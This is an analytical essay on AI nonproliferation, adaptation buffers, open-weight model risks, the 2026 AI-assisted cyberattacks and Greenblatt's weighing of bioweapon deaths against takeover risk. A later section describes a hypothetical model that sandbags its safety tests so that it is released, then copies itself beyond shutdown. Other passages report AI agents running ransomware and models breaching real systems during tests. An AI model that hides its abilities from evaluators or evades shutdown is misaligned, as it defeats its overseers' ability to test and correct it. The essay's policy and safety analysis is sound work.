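Safety funders seldom mentioned open-weight releases in public, but two policy proposals from the spring of 2025 addressed the spread of dangerous AI abilities. In March, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed keeping such abilities away from terrorists. A few weeks later Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and former OpenAI board member, replied that a lasting ban would become more oppressive and less effective as AI got cheaper. She wanted governments to use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it.

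### Chips, weights and safeguards

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to dominate the world or get out of control. They consider terrorists less predictable, so they want to limit what terrorists can do. They call this nonproliferation, after the agreements that keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands.

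Their plan starts with treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also time signals from known landmarks to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch off if they were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

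Developers would also have to protect their weights against well-funded terrorist groups and employees who want to release a model on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask for protection against the best state spies, because they think it would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at American companies. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal it, because a public release also gives the model to terrorists. They suggest an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. This would be a fixed limit, unlike a test of marginal risk.

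The rest of the plan covers models that companies offer as services. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and interrupt them when their internal activity suggests work on weapons. A virologist who proved her identity could get fuller access than an anonymous customer. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would share liability if someone used its model to cause great harm. Few of these measures would work on a model with published weights.

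Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train models and their benchmark scores. This is a good reason to expect the best models to need the most chips, but it doesn't show that a given level of ability will always need the same number. DeepSeek's V3, for example, had recently outperformed an open model trained with over ten times as much computing.

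### Two kinds of target

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that better AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people will try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that one successful attempt could kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger.

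Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed level of capability. The frontier is whatever the most capable models are at a given time. Training them costs more each year, so few organisations can do it and a government can keep track of those that can. A fixed level of capability might be enough to help a novice hack the American power grid. The cost of reaching such a level falls quickly after a model first reaches it, as it did with GPT-3.

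A given kind of misuse requires a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making smallpox is just as dangerous after newer models have surpassed it. A government that wants to permanently keep this ability from terrorists therefore has to control a growing number of ever cheaper systems.

Toner compares this to a world in which advances in bomb design keep reducing the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. They would intrude on far more people and still miss more weapons. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is partly why nonproliferation has been workable.

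AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no real equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes. The article concludes that controls can delay the spread of AI and that governments should decide how to use the extra time.

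Some supporters of open models argue only that nonproliferation would be draconian and wouldn't work. Toner objects that this leaves the original danger in place.

### From five years to a few months

A simple calculation shows how quickly a fixed target becomes hard to control. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train the first model with a dangerous ability, and the cost of matching it falls fourfold each year, the rate Amodei estimated in his essay on DeepSeek. After t years the cost is

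C(t) = $100 million / 4ᵗ.

The last column below assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour, that training takes three months, and that all the savings come from needing fewer chips.

| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 23,000 |
| 1 | $25 million | 5,800 |
| 2 | $6.3 million | 1,400 |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 360 |
| 4 | $390,000 | 90 |
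| 5 | $98,000 | 23 |

An official can track an order for 23,000 chips, but 23 chips fit in three ordinary servers, and a system that tracked every group of that size would cover a great many universities and small companies. If the cost fell more slowly, this problem would arise later, but it would still arise. If the cost fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, the rate implied by the early estimates for GPT-3, it would reach $100,000 in about 6.7 years.

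An attacker has to wait this long only if nobody publishes a comparable model. Once a developer releases the weights, the attacker pays to run the model instead of training it. Open release therefore shortens the wait from about five years to the open-closed gap, the time by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. Britain's AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack in 2026 cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models.

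This makes a limited form of nonproliferation more feasible than the uranium comparison suggests. For the first few years, only well-funded developers can train a model with the dangerous ability, so a government can persuade or oblige those developers to wait before they publish, without having to police individuals. Toner supports some delay of this kind. The ban on publishing expert virologist models could also provide a delay, but a permanent ban would eventually have to bind everyone who could afford three servers.

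Even a temporary ban would need China's cooperation, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate out of self-interest, as it and the Soviet Union did with the United States on weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese developer Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3 for safety in August 2026, but only by two weeks, and a useful international delay would have to be much longer.

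### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security training and others to an expert. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

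AISI also ran longer tests in which a model had to break into a simulated company network. One involved 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put less weight on this result because it had fewer tests of this kind and couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The networks also had no human defenders. AISI's range of four to seven months combines the two results.

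In the same month CAISI (2026), the American testing body, compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of a closed model from February, and its general ability with that of one from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements that combine many benchmarks into one index, and includes a separate index for hacking.

| Source and date | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
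|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, models of early to mid-2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap in general ability as widening slightly. The October estimate for hacking used a newer open model, GLM-5.3, but also a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that AISI's trend reversed.

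The choice of tests may matter more than these changes. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and only four to six months behind on public ones. The longer gap may be closer to the difference in real use, since developers can't train for private tests.

All these estimates are shorter than the "couple of years" that Toner gave in 2025 as the usual time for an ability to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

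### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, she suggests helping the operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and treatments that work against many germs. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in either field.

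Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers could keep frontier models private for a while, as most already do. Researchers could also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biological work. If officials see an ability coming a year before it appears in a frontier model, and open models match it six months after that, they have 18 months to prepare instead of six. Better forecasting requires no control over who uses AI, and when open models are only a few months behind, it could add more time than any delay developers are likely to accept.

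Much of this reasoning had appeared a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguished policies that change which AI abilities exist or who gets them from policies that reduce the harm once people have them. It called the second approach adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where people build flood defences as well as cutting emissions. It also noted that controls on AI above a fixed level of ability would apply to ever smaller developers, and eventually perhaps to individual citizens.

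They divided adaptation into three stages, with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write fake emails and break into a company's computers. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make an attempt less likely to succeed by training staff and restricting access to sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, the company can limit the damage, for example by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or how he got it.

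Bernardi and colleagues also thought adaptation could make open release safer, letting society enjoy more of its benefits. Toner gives this point little emphasis, but it is a strong reason for supporters of open models to pay for defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had asked for evidence of misuse after the LLaMA leak, make a similar case for what they call resilience. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of models by a few months at most, and that it is brittle because it depends on one barrier. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences.

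Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software that automatically searches for flaws in other software. Such tools have long outperformed unaided people, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them widely because they knew their own systems better than attackers did and had money to spend on testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes were painful and that, for a time, teenagers could bring down major websites.

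They worry more than Toner does about government power. They think a serious attempt at nonproliferation would require licences for models and limits on what researchers can publish, and that officials would have to extend these powers with each new technology. But they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, so in practice they disagree little with Toner.

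They also explain why governments have done so little. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the president, whereas resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and small businesses to act together. This is a serious difficulty for their own proposal, because a policy that would work better if everyone carried it out may do less good than a cruder one that a government can enforce.

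### The attacks of 2026

Hacking is the first real test of whether people use an adaptation buffer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, warned early that it expected AI hacking tools to spread to more states and criminals in the period to 2027. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's prediction that AI would strengthen existing methods of attack instead of creating new ones, and that the gap would widen between organisations able to keep up and the rest.

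In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. Some defenders used the following months well. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software fixes as AI uncovered old flaws, according to The Record. The British government announced £90 million for digital defences, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The wave did arrive, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

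Attackers were learning too. In July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware attack run by an AI agent that rewrote part of its attack code in 31 seconds. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it encrypted the data in a way that kept the victim from recovering it. These mistakes limit how many ransoms a criminal can collect, but the victim still loses the data.

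*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an NCSC post of 24 November, described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers had designed these frameworks to test an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attacks had become cheaper largely because people could combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies had also noticed the increase.

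Three weeks earlier, officials had seen no increase in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in fixes. The two statements may be compatible, because many intruders don't need a new flaw. They can look for a forgotten password or an unprotected connection, which an AI agent does quickly and persistently.

The NCSC did not publish the number of attacks or estimate how many used open models, so its report doesn't show how much open weights contributed. Closed models were clearly useful to criminals. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and Lawfare describes a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. According to the same article, open models sped up experts' work but could not yet run a whole campaign by themselves. A ban on open weights would not have stopped all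 these attacks, even if every country had enforced it.

But open models also give attackers privacy, as the security researcher Joshua Saxe emphasised in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, shortly after GLM-5.2 came out. Many users rated the model close to leading closed ones, and Saxe pointed out that hackers could run it on eight chips in a warehouse. He expected criminals to begin selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

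Saxe still opposed a policy centred on denying access. At the time, the American government's restrictions kept defenders from using Anthropic's Mythos, while attackers could download GLM-5.2. A buffer helps defenders only if they can use the better model during it, so keeping a frontier model from almost everyone may lengthen the buffer but waste much of it.

The attacks also show the limits of having more time. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Software makers had used the summer to fix flaws at a record rate, but many of the organisations attacked had neglected basic precautions for years. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience. The NCSC's findings support Toner's view that defence can work, but another six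 months would probably not have persuaded these organisations to act.

Some defensive work also creates new risks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. For flaws like these, the buffer is the few days or weeks between when developers publish a fix and when users install it, however far open models trail closed ones.

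Defenders also can't automate as freely as attackers, according to David Chismon, a senior NCSC official cited in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Chismon expected attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems were not yet reliable enough. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier tools for finding flaws, because finding a flaw sooner helps a hospital only if someone can fix it without interrupting care.

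### Fast progress and loss of control

Toner thought adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic upheaval or international conflict, or if defences took too long to build. She also warned that someone might find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. The frameworks of autumn 2026 are a mild example, because they let attackers get more out of models they could already use. A buffer measured from one model's release to another's doesn't account for such improvements.

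The pace of AI advances in 2026 makes her concern more pressing. On 1 December, a week after describing the rise in attacks, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The previous large advance had come in April. If such advances arrive every eight months and open models follow about six months later, an organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems will still be preparing for one generation of attacks when the next begins.

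Toner also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have long experience of adjusting to technologies that criminals can use but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. The danger also comes first from the most advanced systems, so measures against it can focus on those. She therefore sees more promise here in some of the measures she rejects as permanent barriers to terrorism. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model. Location checks on chips might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

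Bernardi and colleagues drew this boundary less strictly. One of their examples of adaptation concerned a gradual loss of control as people hand more decisions to AI. Events in 2026 suggest that the two problems overlap, at least in mild cases. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The precautions that keep out a criminal's AI agent would have stopped some of these models too, but it would be unwise to expect them to stop a system that could find weaknesses its makers had never imagined.

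Toner most sharply criticises how some people argue for nonproliferation. In public they talk about hackers and bioterrorists and seem to want permanent restrictions. When she questions them, many turn out to worry at least as much about AI takeover, and to expect such rapid progress that the restrictions would matter only briefly. In practice they often want a delay of a year or two in open releases, or better protection against Chinese theft, and she largely agrees with them. She suspects that they emphasise misuse because takeover sounds "wacky" and stopping terrorists sounds respectable. She calls this a "fig leaf" and thinks it makes them less credible, because listeners hear a demand for permanent and intrusive control.

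Toner names nobody, so outsiders can't check how common this is. A person can also sincerely fear both dangers. The charge doesn't fit Hendrycks and colleagues, who discuss loss of control openly and at length, and Toner believes they mean what they wrote about terrorists.

The distinction still affects how to judge a proposal. A two-year delay would not protect permanently against bioterrorism, but it could be valuable to someone who expects the decisive period for AI takeover to be short. That person would also have to explain why the delay should apply to open models, when closed developers own the most advanced systems, which are the most likely to escape control. Amodei's argument about China offers one answer, because the leading companies have less time for safety work if a rival learns from published models.

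## Greenblatt's estimate of deaths against takeover risk, 2025

Toner had complained that some people who feared an AI takeover talked in public about terrorists because it sounded more respectable. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who also fears a takeover, advised like-minded people not to campaign against the open models then expected. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He still thought publishing them would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to make later, more powerful AI safer and the public would take AI more seriously.

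"In expectation" means the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In most years nobody would die, and a small chance of a pandemic accounts for nearly all of the 100,000 expected deaths.

Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to reach that level soon, if they had not already. OpenAI's o3 and two other models had beaten expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and he knew of no public test that ruled out the danger. He thought it perhaps 35% likely that o3, with skilled prompting, was already capable of giving that much help.

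### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people. He thought that open models of this kind would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". These numbers don't quite produce his total:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year.

To reach 100,000 deaths, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Greenblatt may instead have been counting worse pandemics, since a rise of 0.1 points would be enough if the average pandemic killed 100 million people. He noted that a few pandemics kill far more people than the rest, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. He did not publish a calculation that shows which explanation is right, so the figure is best read as a judgement that could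 be wrong by a factor of three or more.

Greenblatt compared open release with a world in which closed models have strong safeguards against this use. If those safeguards are weak, as most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found, some of the 100,000 deaths would happen even without open release.

Greenblatt thought such a release would be harmful if takeover were not a concern. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage from the deaths would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of the world's economic output. He doubted that publishing the weights, instead of selling access to the same model, would add that much to the economy.

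One reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics. Epidemics since 1900 have killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year. At that rate, about 2.36 million people would die in 2025, so 100,000 more deaths would be an increase of about 4%. The reader asked whether anyone had formally modelled the danger. Greenblatt replied that people had, using expert surveys, but that he thought the work was not yet public.

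Two such efforts appeared later that year. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups. He estimated how many people could make a virus without being stopped, how many of those would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He then supposed AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. In this scenario, the number of capable people rose from 89,000 to 981,000. Far fewer than one in a million of them would try in a given year, but an epidemic from such an attack became about seven times as likely.

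The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025.

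The institute later asked a different group to predict the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the result, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

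| Who made the estimate | What AI is assumed to do | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Significantly help amateurs make bioweapons, with open weights | Up by "somewhat more than" 0.1 points | About 100,000 extra |
| Righetti | Help 10% more graduates make a virus, and plan attacks | 0.15% to 1.0% | 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% to 0.6% | 2,000 to 8,000 |
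| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Match top virologists on a written test | 0.3% to 1.5% | Not estimated |
| Parry and colleagues | Make novices five times as successful in a repeat of the trial | 0.3% to 0.7% | Not estimated |

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths looks high compared with the others, but he estimates a smaller rise in probability. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how many people an epidemic would kill. The experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points would produce 100,000 expected deaths if the average epidemic killed about 8 million people, and the survey covered only epidemics that killed more than 100,000.

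Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is also a median, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. The average is well above the median because the worst cases are so much worse than the typical one. If his results follow a log-normal curve, as such quantities often do, the average is roughly 60,000 to 80,000, fairly close to Greenblatt's figure. Righetti also thought AI that helped discover new viruses could raise the median to 50,000.

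None of this shows that the number is right, since these people were all estimating something that has never happened. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as a future event. An added risk of 0.33% a year would produce about one pandemic every 300 years, so a year or two without one would not show that the number is wrong.

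### A cut of 1 in 80,000

Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He did not calculate how much a release would have to reduce that chance to make up for the deaths it caused. As an illustration, take a world of eight billion people and suppose that a takeover would kill all of them. A cut of Δ in its probability saves 8 billion × Δ lives in expectation, and this equals 100,000 when

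Δ = 100,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/80,000.

This is 0.00125 percentage points, so the chance of takeover would have to fall from 30% to 29.99875%. The figure covers one year of deaths. If a release brought the danger forward by three years, the necessary cut would be about 1 in 27,000. The cut would also have to be larger if some people survived a takeover. Greenblatt expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes together. With a 30% chance of takeover, this implies that a takeover kills at most two thirds of people on average, so the one-year cut has to be at least 1 in 53,000. But he also cared about humanity losing its influence over the future, and counting that loss would make a smaller cut sufficient.

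With a threshold this low, almost any useful safety research seems to justify the release, but nobody could observe an effect this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 21 billion worlds where the model was released and 21 billion otherwise identical worlds where it was not. Forecasters' estimates of takeover risk differ by whole percentage points, thousands of times more than this effect.

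More careful modelling would not solve this, because an estimate accurate to 1 in 80,000 would require analysts to list all the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and assign a probability to each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't do either.

It is uncertain whether open weights lower or raise the risk of takeover. Greenblatt acknowledged that they also help people outside the leading companies make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad. He suggested more tentatively that open weights might slow progress by reducing the leading companies' profits. Suppose that safety research on an open model lowers the chance of takeover by 0.10 percentage points and faster general progress raises it by 0.09. The net reduction is 0.01 points, eight times what the calculation requires. If faster progress instead raises the chance by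 0.11 points, the release has made takeover more likely and has also killed people in pandemics. Telling these cases apart would require estimating two very speculative quantities to within about 10%.

An equally small increase in takeover risk would double the harm, so the small threshold is no reason for confidence. Greenblatt judged that the net effect was good but did not fully justify this in the post, because it depended on hard questions about the value of extra research and public awareness.

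His conclusion also relies on thinking takeover quite likely. The release has to remove one part in 24,000 of the total risk if that risk is 30%, but one part in 800 if it is 1%. Many forecasters agreed with his ordering of the risks, though they generally did not share his level of alarm. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. However, they made those forecasts before the LLaMA leak.

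### What researchers did with the weights

Greenblatt expected outside researchers to benefit from fine-tuning open models, studying their internals and working with versions that do not refuse requests. Tse and colleagues add that other scientists can check a developer's claims about a published model's abilities and safety.

A commenter on the post disputed how much of this had happened, having looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and found very little. Researchers mostly used smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen series. If so, a developer could publish its small models and keep its largest one private, and researchers would lose little. Small models would become able to help a terrorist somewhat later than large ones. Developers could also filter all biology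 data out of their training at less commercial cost, because customers who cared about biology would be using a large model anyway.

This reply is the most useful because it suggests a different policy, such as DeepSeek releasing its six distilled models without R1. Someone answered that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion weights, which could be close to the frontier, and would move to bigger ones. The same person saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter for safety and some chance that they would matter a great deal. The original commenter also expected large models to become more useful as the tools for studying them improved. In 2026, Casper and colleagues credited R1 with making independent research possible near the frontier, so the evidence available in June 2025 may have been too early to show this benefit.

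Greenblatt also pointed out that the benefit of open release would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Seger and colleagues had recommended such access in 2023. It would not help terrorists, so Greenblatt's case for open release depends partly on companies failing to provide it.

The effect on public awareness is harder to judge. R1 attracted attention, but politicians in Washington responded to it mainly as a Chinese product. That kind of awareness could reduce takeover risk if it leads to sensible rules, or increase it if it makes the United States and China rush. Another commenter worried that COVID seemed to have made societies more reactive and worse at thinking, so a wave of bioterrorism might damage humanity's judgement just when it had to make decisions about AI. The same commenter was also concerned that a country such as North Korea, which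 probably can't build a frontier model, could fine-tune one.

Other readers doubted that there were many terrorists. One recalled a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier asked for ideas for cheap and devastating attacks. People sent in plenty, yet real terrorists seldom try to maximise damage. Greenblatt agreed that there were few potential bioterrorists but said his estimate already allowed for this, because the probability was low enough that a handful of slightly competent attempts would account for it.

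### A model that hides what it can do

One commenter described a more direct way that open release could lead to extinction. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, which safety researchers call sandbagging. The developer would conclude that the model was harmless and publish the weights. The model could then copy itself from one computer to another, and nobody would be able to shut it down.

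This combines the worst features of misuse and misalignment, because the tests miss the problem and the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about testing in general, without assuming deception. A bad result is clear reason for alarm, but a good one is much less reassuring because the testers may have missed something.

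A developer can reduce the danger by training the model to do its best on the tests, much as OpenAI did when it made a deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss. This works less well if the model can also hide its abilities during training. In mid-2025 the scenario was probably far-fetched, since a model that could survive on its own would have passed one of the limits Greenblatt set for open release. He admitted that developers might underestimate a model. The objection grows stronger as models improve, and it applies to the releases he considered safe from takeover.

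### Imposing deaths for an uncertain gain

Greenblatt did not endorse the releases and said he would not campaign for them. He called them "a large tax in blood" in exchange for a very uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and on its own authority, unless an impartial, legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

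That condition bears on the main moral objection. Most of the people who would die in a pandemic have no influence over an AI company and no share in its profits. Many people think it wrong to expose strangers to a serious danger for a speculative benefit, even if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. The objection is stronger when whoever makes the estimate can't be sure that the benefit exists.

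One defence of the trade considers a single person's risk. If 100,000 of eight billion people die in an average year, each person's added risk is 1 in 80,000. Someone whose chance of dying in a takeover falls by more than that is better off and has a reason to agree in advance. This would be a strong defence of a vaccine with rare side effects, because trials can measure both the benefit and the harm. For an open model, the benefit is a guess, and people who reject the guess have no reason to consent. If Greenblatt is right, refusing to publish also has a moral downside, but a company that refuses does not add to anyone's risk of dying in an attack.

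He advised the people who worry most about takeover not to describe such a release as harmful overall, and not to press companies for new promises to withhold these models. Otherwise they would be opposing something that was probably good by their own standards, and starting a conflict with supporters of open models, who are numerous in several important groups. Berger had expressed a similar regret about that conflict.

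Greenblatt did want them to criticise companies that broke existing promises, tested carelessly or misled people about danger. He thought a company that wanted to weaken a promise should explain the downsides in public, though he doubted that any would. He was not persuaded that they should oppose early releases to set a precedent for later ones, since that would mean a large fight over a demand people did not fully believe in. A commenter disagreed, arguing that somebody who calls a release a terrible idea beforehand will be more credible if it goes wrong.

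He also wanted developers to reduce the number of deaths. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a determined terrorist could train it back in. Better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the danger at this level of ability. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey were similarly hopeful, estimating that the chance of a large epidemic would reach 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help, but would fall back to 0.4% with screening and better AI safeguards. Those safeguards included keeping frontier models' weights closed, so the result does not show that screening could make open release equally safe. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reported the first serious bipartisan legislation to make DNA screening compulsory.

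Greenblatt became slightly more willing to support a particular release when OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. He estimated that it would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths. He gave the model only a 25% chance of having really reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, and said his estimate of deaths would have been higher if other companies had not already released open models of similar ability. By the same calculation as before, the release would offset 2,000 deaths if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by only 1 in 4 million. He tentatively supported it, partly because he expected it to help Redwood's own research, but was reluctant to endorse it strongly because of the deaths it might cause.

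### When open release would become harmful

Greenblatt thought his conclusion would probably reverse once models passed certain levels of ability:

| Ability | Why open release becomes worse |
|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research, perhaps by making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast | Anyone with the weights and enough computing could help bring dangerous AI closer |
| Surviving and copying itself without human help | Nobody could shut down a misaligned model that had spread |
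| Significantly speeding up research on new bioweapons | Attackers would no longer be limited to known viruses |

He was less certain about the third than about the first. He also opposed releases that would reveal important training methods to competitors, although this was seldom the deciding factor because most companies leaked so much. He might come to favour very capable open models if researchers basically solved misalignment and the danger from bioweapons was manageable by then.

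By late 2026 AI may have reached the first of these levels inside one company, sooner than Greenblatt had expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the main estimate: Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems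 build better AI systems.)

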